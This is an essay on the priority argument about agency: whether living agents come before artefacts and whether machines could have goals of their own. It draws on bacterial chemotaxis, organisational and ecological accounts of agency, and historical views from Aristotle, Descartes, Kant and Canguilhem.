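# Does agency come before technology? Living agents, artefacts and the question of machine agency

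## The argument that living agents come before machines

In the philosophy of biology and technology, the priority claim is that living agency comes before artefacts. An agent is something that acts rather than merely being moved by other things, as a cat does when it jumps off a wall rather than slipping. What else an agent needs is disputed. An artefact is an object that someone made or altered on purpose, such as a tool, a machine or a computer program. Many philosophers and biologists think that living things were pursuing goals long before anyone built anything, and that tools and machines get their purposes from those who make and use them. They conclude that a machine that seems to act is only carrying out someone else's aims. Others accept most of this history but doubt that it settles what a machine is or could become.

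The claim draws on a contrast between natural things and artefacts that goes back to Aristotle. He held that a natural thing has the source of its characteristic changes inside itself. An oak feeds, grows and makes more oaks because of what it is. A bed does none of these things. It can burn, but *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (Fourie, 2025) explains that it burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Later writers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic purposes. An intrinsic purpose is a goal that belongs to the system itself, as staying alive seems to belong to an organism. An extrinsic purpose is a goal that a maker or user gives the system. A knife is for cutting because people make knives and cut with them.

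Much twentieth-century biology played down the contrast between organisms and artefacts and treated organisms as if someone had designed them. The philosopher Michael Ruse wrote in 1981 that "the artifact model is the key to biological teleology" (explanation by purposes). The doctoral dissertation *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025) argues instead that we understand what an artefact is for only through the agents who do things with it, so artefacts cannot be the model for explaining agents.

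### The argument in steps

Applied to machines, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Living agents existed before there was any technology.
2. Artefacts have purposes only because agents give them purposes.
3. So a machine's purposes are the purposes of its makers or users.
4. So a machine is not an agent in its own right.

Few people would deny that living agents came before machines, though they disagree about how early agency appeared. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, finds it in bacteria and insects, long before anything on Earth could think. *Biological agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, makes the more basic objection that "agency" explains nothing about organisms that evolved feedback mechanisms do not explain better. If that is right, organisms differ less from machines than the argument suggests, whether or not machines have agency.

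The standard definition of an artefact supports step 2. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, philosophers usually take artefacts to be objects that someone made intentionally to accomplish some purpose. Karen Neander thought the designer's state of mind was enough to determine an artefact's function, meaning what it is for. If the designer believes or hopes that the thing will have a certain effect, and chooses it for that effect, then that effect is its function. Beth Preston disagrees, arguing that people form their intentions in a world of existing objects. Only someone who lives among both plates and potted plants, for example, can intend to use a plate as a plant saucer. On her view, it makes no sense to ask whether the purpose or the function came first. This is a difficulty for the idea that a lone designer gives purposes to neutral matter, although the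 process Preston describes still involves people.

The argument then seems to extend easily to machines. Fourie calls the ends of AI systems "extrinsic in precisely the way that the bed's function is extrinsic". *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) observes that when a deployed system fails to do what its manufacturers and operators want, they modify it, much as they would repair any other tool. The paper then immediately concludes that such systems have no agency in any meaningful sense.

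### Four meanings of "before"

The word "before" covers several relations, and in ordinary cases some can hold without others. Trilobites came before tulips only in time, since trilobites did not produce tulips and are not needed to explain them. A baker comes before her loaf in causal production because she made it, but once the loaf is baked, it does not depend on her to remain bread.

Another kind of priority is priority in explanation. It is easy to explain football without mentioning a goalkeeper's gloves, but nobody can say what the gloves are for without mentioning football. There is also priority in what a purpose depends on. A banknote is money only because people accept it, and if everyone stopped accepting it tomorrow, it would just be paper. This kind of priority is stronger than the baker's, because it holds for as long as the thing has the feature in question.

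Priority in time establishes only step 1. Causal production adds that agents built the machines, which explains how machines could have acquired purposes. But a person can also produce things that have no purpose, such as sawdust.

Step 2 of the argument needs priority in explanation, and Nahas provides the main support for it. Suppose Peter is banging in a nail with a rock because he has no hammer. If asked what the rock is for, we would mention the nail and perhaps the table he is building. The goal explains the choice of means, not the other way round. Somebody else might use the same rock to hold a door open, and then it would have another function. Nahas concludes that a function is always a function for someone, in some activity, and that there is no further fact about what the rock is for "in itself".

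Step 3 rests on the idea that artefacts depend on their authors. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Risto Hilpinen's condition that an artefact's existence and some of its properties depend on what its author intended it to be. Lynne Rudder Baker gives the example of a cosmic ray that happens to turn a sheet of scrap metal red, with white lettering. The result would not be a stop sign, because nobody meant it to stop traffic.

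### The missing premise

None of these relations is enough by itself to establish step 4. Parents come before their children in time and in causal production, and often in explanation. A girl may play the violin because her father wanted a violinist in the family, but she is still the one playing, and at some point the ambition may become hers. So the origin of a goal does not, in general, determine whose goal it is now.

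Dependence looks more promising for the defender of the argument. If a machine's goals would vanish once people stopped caring about them, as a banknote's value would, then the machine has no goals of its own. But it is unclear whether they would vanish. Suppose a heating system still keeps the rooms of an abandoned house at nineteen degrees. One person will say that the system lost its purpose when the tenants left and is now only a mechanism, while another will say that it is still aiming at nineteen degrees. To settle this, they would have to agree on what it is to have a goal, and knowing the boiler's history would not help them do that.

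Two premises would complete the argument. The first is that an agent in its own right must have purposes of its own. The second is that a thing which gets purposes from makers and users cannot also have, or later acquire, purposes of its own. The second premise is the problem. A machine considered *as an artefact* has only extrinsic purposes, almost by definition, just as a bed considered as a bed has no tendency to burn. But the same object may have other features under another description, and the bed does tend to burn when considered as wood.

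Wong (2025) similarly argues in *Interrogating artificial agency* that what agency consists in need not depend on how it evolved, because engineers can build systems with no biological precedent. Wong also considers the view that a machine's agency is parasitic on human agency, and replies that a parasitic agent would still be acting. This reply is inadequate, because a sceptic who calls machine agency parasitic may mean that it is agency in name only, like the "acting" of a puppet.

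People draw two conclusions from this argument. The weak one is that the purposes of existing machines come from people, and the strong one is that nothing people make could ever have purposes of its own. Hossaini accepts the weak conclusion and rejects the strong. *Modelling the Threat from AI* argues that present-day systems pursue only goals that others assign to them, but that machines that seek out energy and reproduce themselves could arise, by design or by accident, long before any machine is superintelligent. Hossaini therefore recommends engineering standards against machines that harvest energy directly from their surroundings, and worldwide energy audits to catch any that do.

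Statements of the strong conclusion often claim less than they first appear to. The subtitle of Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) says that artificial "agents" are not "(and won't be)" proper agents, which is a prediction and not a claim that they could not be. *AI Narrative Breakdown* limits its verdict to the period before artificial general intelligence. Nahas does write that what makes an artefact purposive "can never be" an intrinsic fact about it, but this claim is about the functions of artefacts and leaves open whether some object that people built might also be an agent.

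### Three accounts of what an agent is

How much of the argument survives depends on what agency requires, and the main answers fall into three families.

The standard theory of agency in philosophy, which owes most to Donald Davidson, is that agents act on beliefs and desires, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains. You flip a switch because you want light and believe the switch will provide it, and this desire and belief both cause your movement and make sense of it. On this theory, a being is an agent if it has the right sort of internal states and they cause its behaviour in the right way, however it came to have them. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports a similar account from Christian List, who counts suitably organised firms and states as agents and thinks that electronic hardware could support agency as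 well as biological hardware can. Anyone who accepts such a view and still wants to defend step 4 has to show that machines lack beliefs and desires, not just that they are artefacts.

The standard theory fits bacteria badly. Davidson thought that only creatures with language have beliefs, so on his view the living agents of step 1 would be human beings. Philosophers who want to include simpler organisms look instead to self-maintaining organisation. In Mossio's version, a system is an agent if its organisation makes its interactions with the environment possible and those interactions help maintain that organisation. A bacterium that swims and finds sugar meets this definition because it needs the sugar to maintain itself.

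This approach gives step 4 its best support, because its defenders have said that artificial systems do not reach even minimal agency. But their argument depends on the machines' failure to maintain themselves, so a machine that did maintain itself in the required way would qualify, whoever built it. Not everyone sympathetic to the approach treats self-maintenance as decisive. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes it as one diagnostic among several, not as a test that separates every organism from every possible machine.

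The third family starts from the observer. If you know that Krisztina loves Handel, you can predict, without knowing anything about her brain, that she will buy a ticket when the opera stages *Orlando*. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals when treating it as having them lets us predict its behaviour and see patterns that we would otherwise miss. This view poses no obvious obstacle to agency in machines. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies it to AI, arguing that someone who looked only at the low-level algorithms would fail to capture what the systems can do as agents.

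The usual worry is that people see agents far too readily. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that viewers attributed agency to simple moving geometric figures. Wong adds that we would surely take back the attribution if we found nothing inside a system that could plausibly support it. A defender of priority might also object that goals that depend on an interpreter are still extrinsic. But Krisztina's goals would then depend on an interpreter too, so they would no longer differ from the machine's in this respect.

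### Machine agency "of external origin"

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) present a current version of the priority argument. They say that when machines appear to express agency, "it is of external origin" and reflects the agency of the humans who created them. They had earlier contributed to *Future Threats*, by De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019), which discussed whether the danger from machines lies in their agency or in their intelligence.

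They work with a definition from the self-maintenance family. An agent does something by itself, according to its own goals or norms, and changes its surroundings to its own benefit. It must also anticipate outcomes, choose among options and be capable of failing. At the minimal level, they say, only cells meet this standard. Viruses do not, because their organisation cannot produce such behaviour without a host cell. Ecosystems are complex and contain agents, but are not agents themselves.

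Much of their case concerns how precarious life is. An organism has to find food, avoid being eaten, and keep making its own chemical components against the drift towards disorder. They argue that an AI system could not maintain or reproduce itself, or generate its own hardware, which people design. This is persuasive about the machines we have, but less so about all future machines, because engineers might one day supply the missing ability, as Hossaini fears.

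Soto and Sonnenschein also appeal to history. A flame appears wherever conditions allow, whereas an organism comes only from an earlier organism and belongs to a long line of descent. This seems true of every organism we know, but it cannot be a requirement for agency in general, because the first living things had no living parents. Even if life began gradually and no single ancestor was the first agent, agency would still have arisen from things that were not agents. We would need a further reason to think that this could happen only once, or only without human help.

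Their argument from materials has the widest implications. A hammer can be steel or stone, and software is independent of the hardware that runs it, but an organism's functions are inseparable from its particular proteins, DNA and membranes. They take this to suggest that agency is also inseparable from living material. If they are right, no arrangement of silicon will ever be an agent, and something close to the strong conclusion follows. Their evidence is that all the agents they recognise are made of such material, which is a good reason to be cautious about machines but does not show that the material is necessary. Even if it were, the requirement would be about what agents are made of, and an object that people built out of living cells would meet it.

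Soto and Sonnenschein's last reason bears most directly on step 4, because it concerns what the machine is like now rather than its origins. They ask who judges whether a supposed AI agent's action has succeeded. The agency is intrinsic if the machine judges this and extrinsic if its creator does. The question draws on the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who held that living things are not indifferent to the conditions of their own lives, and that this is why an animal can be ill and a planet cannot. Soto and Sonnenschein say only that the question would be "problematic" to decide for an AI system.

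They conclude that machine agency is "unlikely" rather than impossible, which fits the evidence they give. They also hold that any harm from AI would be wholly attributable to the people who design and use it. That moral claim could be true even if machines were agents. A dog is an agent, for example, but someone who trains it to bite is responsible for the bites.

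## A bacterium swimming toward food, and what makes its goals its own

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the intestines of humans and other mammals, swims towards food. Biologists call this chemotaxis, movement towards or away from a chemical, and they know the mechanism almost molecule by molecule. But biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the bacterium has the goal of reaching food or only moves as if it did. It has no brain, and nobody designed it. If it is an agent, then agency is far older than tools and does not depend on thought.

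### How the cell finds food

The cell moves by rotating several long filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random direction. Runs last about a second and tumbles about a tenth of a second, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. The cell cannot steer towards anything and can only change how long it runs before the next tumble.

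*Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* describes the chain of signals that controls this. The cell has five kinds of receptor, proteins in its membrane that bind to chemicals outside. An enzyme attached to them, CheA, passes phosphate groups to a smaller protein, CheY. CheY then drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which makes the cell tumble. When an attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the run lasts longer.

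That alone would not lead the cell to food, because in a uniformly rich broth it would tumble less everywhere. It needs to respond to whether the concentration is rising. Two more enzymes make this possible by adding and removing methyl groups on the receptors, which adjusts the receptors' sensitivity to the current level of attractant. The adjustment takes a few seconds, so the methyl groups still reflect the earlier level. If the level is higher now, the cell tumbles less. Runs towards the food therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts closer. A person in thick fog could find a bakery this way, by walking on while the smell of bread got stronger and turning at random when it faded.

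*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some other bacteria can compare chemical concentrations along the length of their bodies as they crawl over a surface.

*E. coli* is not especially good at chemotaxis. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, measured how much useful information the signalling inside single cells carries, and found it was about a hundred times less than they calculated a cell could get from the molecules arriving at its receptors. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, notes that in simulations an ideal cell, using all the information available, drifted towards food only a few times faster. If the real cell finds enough to eat, it is hard to say that anything has gone wrong for it, even though an engineer might call it wasteful. This suggests that the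 bacterium has a standard different from the engineer's.

The food gives the cell energy to turn its flagella and material to replace its worn-out proteins, including the receptors and motors that brought it to the food.

### A network that makes its own parts

The organisational account of agency starts from this loop. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for systems whose processes make the components that carry them out, along with the boundary that holds those components together. A cell mainly makes itself, whereas a car factory makes cars and needs other firms to supply its robots and roof.

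The philosophers Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio make the idea more precise with the concept of closure of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water. An enzyme is a constraint too, because it speeds up a reaction and comes out unchanged. The constraints in a cell depend on one another for their production, whereas water does not make the pipe it flows through. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, describes closure as a network of constraints that together produce and maintain themselves.

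A very simple cell could have only two constraints, a catalyst and a membrane, each there partly because of the other. The catalyst turns food into membrane molecules and more catalyst, and the membrane stops the catalyst from drifting away. Both slowly decay, so without the catalyst nothing would repair the membrane, and it would start to leak. The catalyst would soon be too thinly spread to do anything if no membrane held it in.

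Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, use an even simpler metabolism for their simulated bacteria. A material M and an energy source E combine, with the help of a catalyst C, to give more C and some waste. If we leave out the intermediate steps, the amount of catalyst changes like this:

dC/dt = kMEC − dC

Here k measures how well the catalyst works, and the second d, which multiplies C, is the rate at which it decays. The catalyst increases only when kME is greater than d. Suppose a tenth of the catalyst decays every hour. If the local food lets the cell make new catalyst equal to a fifth of the existing amount each hour, the cell grows, but if it can make only a twentieth, the catalyst dwindles until there is no cell left.

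Defenders of the account think good and bad originate with this threshold, since food levels above it are good for the cell and levels below it are bad. Nobody had to choose the threshold, because it depends only on how fast the cell's parts decay and how well they replace one another. A pebble has no such threshold, since it lasts without doing anything. On this account, nobody has to judge whether a bacterium has succeeded, because the cell either keeps itself going or falls apart.

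Moreno counts only some of this self-production as agency. He distinguishes the processes that make the cell what it is from those that manage its interactions with its surroundings, and he counts only the second kind as actions, so swimming is an action but repairing a protein is not. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) disagree in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, where they find agency in the cell's internal maintenance too.

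### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the best-known definition in this tradition. It starts from the idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms, and draws three conditions from that idea.

The first is individuality, which means the system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. The paper argues, following the philosopher Hans Jonas, that not everything can get its identity from an observer, because that observer would need another observer, and so on forever. This is a kind of priority argument. It seems to show that some things must mark themselves off without an observer, but it does not show that a manufactured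 thing could never be one of them.

The second condition is that the system must be the active source of the interaction. A kitten is better off when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. It is surprisingly difficult to say what being the source involves. It cannot just be supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Nor will statistics about who influences whom settle it, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move through the air in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues look instead for a change in the terms of the interaction:

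dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is now the state of the agent, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third breaks this symmetry because, for some period T, the agent's own state changes one of the conditions, p. This happens when the diver's leg muscles push her off the rock into free fall, and when the bacterium's motors reverse.

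The third condition is normativity: the system must regulate what it does by a standard of its own. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they are not actions, because the person does not regulate them by any goal. A system can fail to meet such a standard, as a bacterium does when it doesn't reach food, but a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

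A bacterium meets all three conditions, according to the paper, when its chemotaxis depends on its metabolism, but in the textbook mechanism it may not. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot digest and ignores some that it can. He concluded that the cell responds to what touches its receptors, not to what the chemical does for its metabolism. If chemotaxis worked only this way, it would be more like a reflex. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the problem of reflexes open, but they also say that a subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the agent is in, acts on the agent as an external constraint.

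Egbert and colleagues report that other researchers did find *E. coli* swimming towards glycerol, at concentrations like those at which Adler had seen no attraction, and that its movement towards oxygen depends on its using the oxygen. In another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, blocking the metabolism of an attractant stops the attraction to that chemical but not to others. Egbert and colleagues also simulated cells that have no receptors. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more it tumbles, so well-fed cells stay where they are and starving ones leave. The simulation shows only that such a mechanism could work. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found that simple cells guided only by their surroundings, or only by their metabolism, failed to prolong their survival in some situations, and that a simple switch could combine the two kinds of guidance. So on a strict reading,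 *E. coli* is an agent to the extent that its internal condition affects where it swims, which it probably does to some degree.

### A flame, a virus and a thermostat

The formal version of the definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down without the others. A candle flame comes surprisingly close to meeting it. The flame's heat vaporises the wax, the burning vapour produces the heat, and the rising hot air draws in oxygen. But the flame did not make the wick or the candle, which shape how it burns, so it lacks closure of constraints. It also does nothing different when its fuel runs low and just shrinks until it goes out, whereas a hungry bacterium may swim elsewhere.

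This might not exclude flames. A bigger flame pulls in more air, and someone might describe that as the flame changing the conditions of its interaction with the room. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether to treat something as a changed condition or as an ordinary variable.

A virus particle outside a cell fails the first condition because it makes none of its own parts and has no metabolism. Once inside, its genes redirect the cell's machinery to make more viruses, but the network that makes them belongs to the host, and the infection often destroys it. The science writer Philip Ball, however, says in *A response to 'Biological agency'* that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, is no less goal-directed in pursuing a bacterium than a fox is in pursuing a hare. The comparison is weak because a phage cannot propel itself and drifts until it meets a bacterium.

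A thermostat comes closest to meeting the second condition, because its state changes how the heater affects the room. It fails the other two. Its parts do not make one another, and people decide whether the boiler belongs to the same system. The thermostat is also no worse off if the room falls to five degrees. On this account, the heating system in the abandoned house has no goal of its own and had none when the tenants were there.

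None of these verdicts depends on what produced the system, because the definition does not mention life, evolution or manufacture. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Unlike some earlier theorists, they do not tie self-maintenance to metabolism, and they think patterns of brain activity, habits or social practices might form networks of the right kind. They are still strict about existing machines. In their view, a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside should not count even as a model of agency, and people usually call robots agents merely because the parts move together or do what the designer wanted.

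So on this account, step 4 of the priority argument holds for thermostats and ordinary robots but would not hold for a machine that really maintained itself.

### Walsh's alternative

The philosopher Denis Walsh starts from organisms' observable behaviour. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* (Desmond, 2023) quotes a definition of agency as "the capacity to pursue a goal-state and sustain that state despite perturbations". We can recognise this capacity without knowing anything about closure. Fulda gives the example of a cheetah chasing a gazelle. Whether the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way. The goal stays the same while the turns vary, so it explains why the cheetah made this turn and not another. An amoeba hunting smaller organisms behaves similarly, although its machinery is quite different.

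Fulda names two marks of such behaviour: persistence, which is keeping to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity, which is changing course when the old one will no longer reach the goal. The single-celled *Stentor roeseli* has a good deal of plasticity. When something keeps irritating it, it switches between several kinds of avoidance in a non-random order.

Walsh calls his account ecological because an agent's goals involve what its surroundings offer. He borrows the word "affordance", meaning an opportunity for action, from the psychologist James Gibson. Dissolved sugar is an affordance for a cell that can swim to it and digest it. Agents also partly make their own opportunities, because a cell meets different conditions when it moves.

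However, guided missiles also show persistence and plasticity. Fulda replies that their goals are derivative because designers set them. But the priority argument is supposed to establish that these goals are derivative, and the missiles' behaviour doesn't establish it, since nobody could tell from a missile's flight path whether its goal was its own.

Behaviour can also leave the goal unclear. James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne point out in *Biological agency* that animals reach death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, yet nobody supposes that death is their goal.

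Fulda thinks each account lacks something the other has. The organisational account identifies the physical basis of agency, but if the chemistry explains everything the cell does, it is unclear why we need to mention goals. Walsh shows why goals are useful in explanation but does not say what sort of physical system has them. Fulda proposes to pick out agents by their behaviour and then use closure to explain how they work. This combination seems better than either account alone. It would exclude the missile because of how the missile works now, without referring to its designers.

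### Whether survival can supply a standard

One might object that the organisational account attributes values too readily. A cell falls apart without food, but a hurricane also dies down without warm water, and we do not say that the hurricane *ought* to stay over the sea. Why should the cell's need for food imply that it ought to get food?

Defenders can answer that a hurricane does not change its path to stay over warm water, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims in ways that help it find food. This real difference explains why we speak of the bacterium as failing, but the answer assumes that continuing to exist is the right measure of success. The account explains how things can go better or worse for the cell, but it does not give anyone a reason to care. This may be enough for minimal agency, though it is much less than people usually mean by "ought".

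A cell that swims towards one of Adler's indigestible attractants gains nothing, even though its receptors and motors are working normally. On the organisational account, we can call this a mistake because the standard is the upkeep of the whole cell, not the normal working of one mechanism. But we can also call it a mistake by appealing to natural selection. The receptors spread because responding to such chemicals usually led the cell's ancestors to food, and this time it did not. So bacteria's mistakes do not show that the standard comes from their own organisation.

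Some behaviour does not help the individual survive. DiFrisco and Gawne describe *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials whose males mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. Males that experimenters kept from mating lived longer. A person on hunger strike is also plainly acting, even though the strike may kill them.

Some defenders reply to the first kind of case by looking beyond the individual to reproduction, which keeps the same organisation going across generations. For the second kind, Barandiaran and colleagues suggest that an agent may be maintaining something other than its body, such as a habit or a coherent way of behaving. Smoking is perhaps the clearest example. Each cigarette helps to sustain the craving, which leads to the next cigarette, while the smoker's lungs get worse. This makes the account more plausible for human beings, but it weakens the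 connection with life, because if a habit can supply its own norms, it is harder to insist that only something with a metabolism could have them.

### Whether biologists need the word

DiFrisco and Gawne think that biologists should stop describing simple organisms as agents. They argue that an organism's goals are either adaptations, which natural selection and feedback mechanisms already explain, or goals that the organism represents in its mind, and bacteria have no minds. A third kind of goal would have nothing left to explain. Saying that a wound heals because the organism aims at healing doesn't help us predict when healing will fail, whereas research on the signalling molecules might.

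They apply the same reasoning to *E. coli*, which can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose. Whether or not we call this a choice, it is a system moving between two stable states, and a pan of heated liquid can switch between patterns of flow without choosing anything. They add that nobody can test whether the "whole organism" causes its behaviour, because an experimenter cannot alter the whole without altering some part.

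Their main target is a 2022 paper that Walsh wrote with the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Sultan replies that there is nothing "spooky" about the proposal, which concerns the physical outcomes of natural processes and does not attribute desires to cells. Ball replies that the critics have mistaken a phenomenon for a rival theory. Photosynthesis is a real process even though we can describe it as light absorption and electron transfer, and nobody thinks that natural selection makes optics unnecessary for understanding vision. In his view, evolution produced agency too, and mechanisms explain it.

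Ball is right that a thing can be real and also have an evolutionary explanation, as human hunger does. But DiFrisco and Gawne can still ask what biologists would discover by grouping such different behaviours together, and so far there are few discoveries to point to. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who believes that all organisms can act, told Quanta Magazine that this was "a really key question". His colleague Henry Potter wants to develop ways of measuring different dimensions of agency, which would be a first step towards answering it. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often just a grander word for flexible behaviour.

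The organisational account is less vulnerable to this criticism than Walsh's. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that a cell's parts depend on one another and keep the cell going. They object only that the word "agency" adds nothing to the explanation. But a definition can mark a real difference between a bacterium and a thermostat even if it does not help predict what the bacterium will do next.

If the critics are nevertheless right, the first agents were animals with complex nervous systems. These animals still came before technology, so step 1 holds, but agency began later than the defender of priority claimed. Agency would also depend on having a mind, so a bacterium would fail to be an agent for the same reason as a thermostat. The defender could then no longer argue that machines are not agents because they do not maintain themselves.

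## A watch, and the claim that its purpose comes from its maker

A watch is the traditional example of a thing with no goals of its own. Once wound, it runs by itself, and each of its wheels has a purpose. But those purposes seem to come from the watchmaker and the people who want to know the time. Philosophers disagree about what a watch lacks, and on some accounts a more advanced machine might have it.

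### Aristotle's bed and the art of ship-building

In *Physics*, Aristotle repeats a thought experiment from Antiphon, an earlier Greek writer. If you buried a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would grow into wood, not another bed, whereas human beings come from human beings.

Aristotle did not think purposes require a mind. Spiders make webs, and plants grow leaves to shade their fruit, without deliberating. For him, a ship differs from a tree because the skill that produces the ship is in the shipbuilder. If the skill were in the timber, he says, the timber would turn into a ship by nature.

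This seems to leave room for an artefact that makes itself, though Aristotle might have resisted the idea. He mentions a doctor who cures himself, where the source of the cure is inside the patient only because the patient happens to be a doctor. Someone could similarly say that self-building timber has its skill only because a clever person put it there. Yet later in the same book Aristotle calls the doctor who treats himself the best illustration of how nature works. He doesn't settle whether it would matter how the skill got into the timber, and the dispute about machines depends on much the same question.

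### Descartes's clocks and fountains

Aristotle also compared the movements of animals with those of automatic puppets. Esposito (2025) points out in *Homo ex Machina* that Aristotle qualified the comparison at once, because animals have sensation and imagination. Ancient writers thought of a machine as a device for doing work that people could not or preferred not to do with their own bodies. Since living bodies were the models for machines, it made little sense to say that a living body *was* a machine.

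In the seventeenth century, René Descartes reversed this order in *Treatise on the Human Being*. He imagined that God had built a machine out of earth, as much like us as possible. Its nerves were like the water pipes in the fountains of the Royal Gardens, and its muscles were like the engines and springs that the water drove. When a visitor to the gardens stepped on a certain flagstone, a statue of Diana bathing hid among the reeds. If he followed her, a statue of Neptune came forward and threatened him with a trident. The statues did not want to hide or threaten anyone, and Descartes thought the body could respond to its surroundings in the same way. He concluded that the body's functions follow from the arrangement of its organs, just as a clock's movements follow from its weights and wheels. He thought human beings also have a rational soul, which he compared to the person in charge of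 the fountains.

In 1641 Descartes considered what it means for such a machine to go wrong. A badly made clock follows the laws of its nature just as closely as a good one. If we say that it departs from its nature when it shows the wrong time, we are using "nature" in a sense that Descartes calls "simply a label which depends on my thought". He applies the same point to the mechanism of a body with dropsy, a disease in which fluid builds up in the tissues. A dry throat makes the body drink, and drinking makes the disease worse. The mechanism still follows its laws, and it counts as disordered only because we compare it with a healthy one.

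The organisational account agrees with Descartes about the clock but not about the body. Showing the wrong time doesn't harm the clock, but the drinking threatens the whole system that maintains the throat and every other part of the body.

Descartes's picture also raises a problem for the argument that a machine's purposes belong to its maker. If animals are machines that God made, then by step 3 their purposes are God's, and a cat is no more an agent in its own right than a watch is. Yet many religious people believe that God made them for a purpose and that they also act for themselves. If those beliefs are consistent, a thing can have a maker with plans for it and still have purposes of its own.

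### Kant's watch and tree

Immanuel Kant took up the watch again in *The Critique of Judgement* (1790). He first imagines someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand of a country that seems uninhabited. This person would conclude that somebody had drawn it, because wind and waves would almost never produce such a figure. A tree looks purposive too, but it is a product of nature. Kant provisionally suggests that a tree is both cause and effect of itself.

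He explains this in three ways. A tree produces other trees of the same kind. It also produces itself as it grows, by turning what it takes in from outside into its own material. And its parts maintain one another, since the tree produces leaves that keep it alive, and stripping them off repeatedly will kill it.

Kant then gives two conditions for what he calls a natural purpose. The parts must be possible only in relation to the whole, and they must produce one another. A watch meets the first condition, because each wheel is there for the sake of the others. But the wheels do not produce one another, and a watch does not make other watches, replace its missing parts or repair itself. In Kant's terms, it has only "moving power", whereas an organism also has "formative power", which it passes on to the material it takes in.

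The organisational account descends from this idea, but uses the catalyst and membrane of a minimal cell where Kant used the leaves and tree. Sfara (2023), in *From technique to normativity*, counts Moreno, Mossio and Walsh among the recent philosophers whom Kant partly inspired.

Kant thought that we have to study even a blade of grass as if its parts served the whole, but he took this as a rule for our investigations, not as evidence that nature really has purposes. We follow the rule by "a distant analogy" with our own purposeful action. On this view, human purposes come first in explanation, and we understand plants partly through them. So a defender of priority who borrows Kant's contrast between the watch and the tree still has to show that the tree's purposes are real.

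### Canguilhem's reversal

Georges Canguilhem, in *Machine and Organism*, complains that philosophers have nearly always explained organisms by machines and hardly ever machines by organisms. His argument against Descartes runs roughly like this:

1. Mechanics explains how a machine runs once it exists.
2. Mechanics does not explain why the machine exists. For that, we need a builder with a goal.
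3. Descartes's animal-machine has a builder, God, who copies it from a living body.
4. So Descartes assumes purpose and life in order to explain life without purpose.

Canguilhem says that Descartes removed purpose from life "in appearance only". We find no purpose in the beating heart because Descartes has put all of it into God's act of making the heart. Canguilhem finds explaining living things as machines circular in a further way, because he thinks that tools and machines are organs of the human species.

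The claim that God copies a living body depends on Descartes's story, in which God makes a machine to resemble us. Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms ≠ Machines*, treats the story as a rhetorical device and notes that in a later work Descartes dropped it and simply called the body a machine. If we drop it too, God no longer has a living body to copy, but he still has a goal in making the machine, so Canguilhem's point about purpose still holds.

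Canguilhem's argument is less effective against a modern biologist who says that the heart is a pump, because she can explain how hearts arose by natural selection, which has no goal. Canguilhem shows that a complete account of a machine has to include its origin. Watches did originate in a purpose, but he doesn't show that everything that works like a machine must have.

Canguilhem concludes more generally that it may seem legitimate to regard biological organisation as necessary for the existence and purpose of machines, as long as "a machine cannot construct itself" and an organism is more than the sum of its parts. Descartes had written that it is as natural for a watch to count the hours as for a tree to produce fruit. Canguilhem reverses the comparison, arguing that the watch's parts are products of human technical activity, which is as organic as the flowering of trees.

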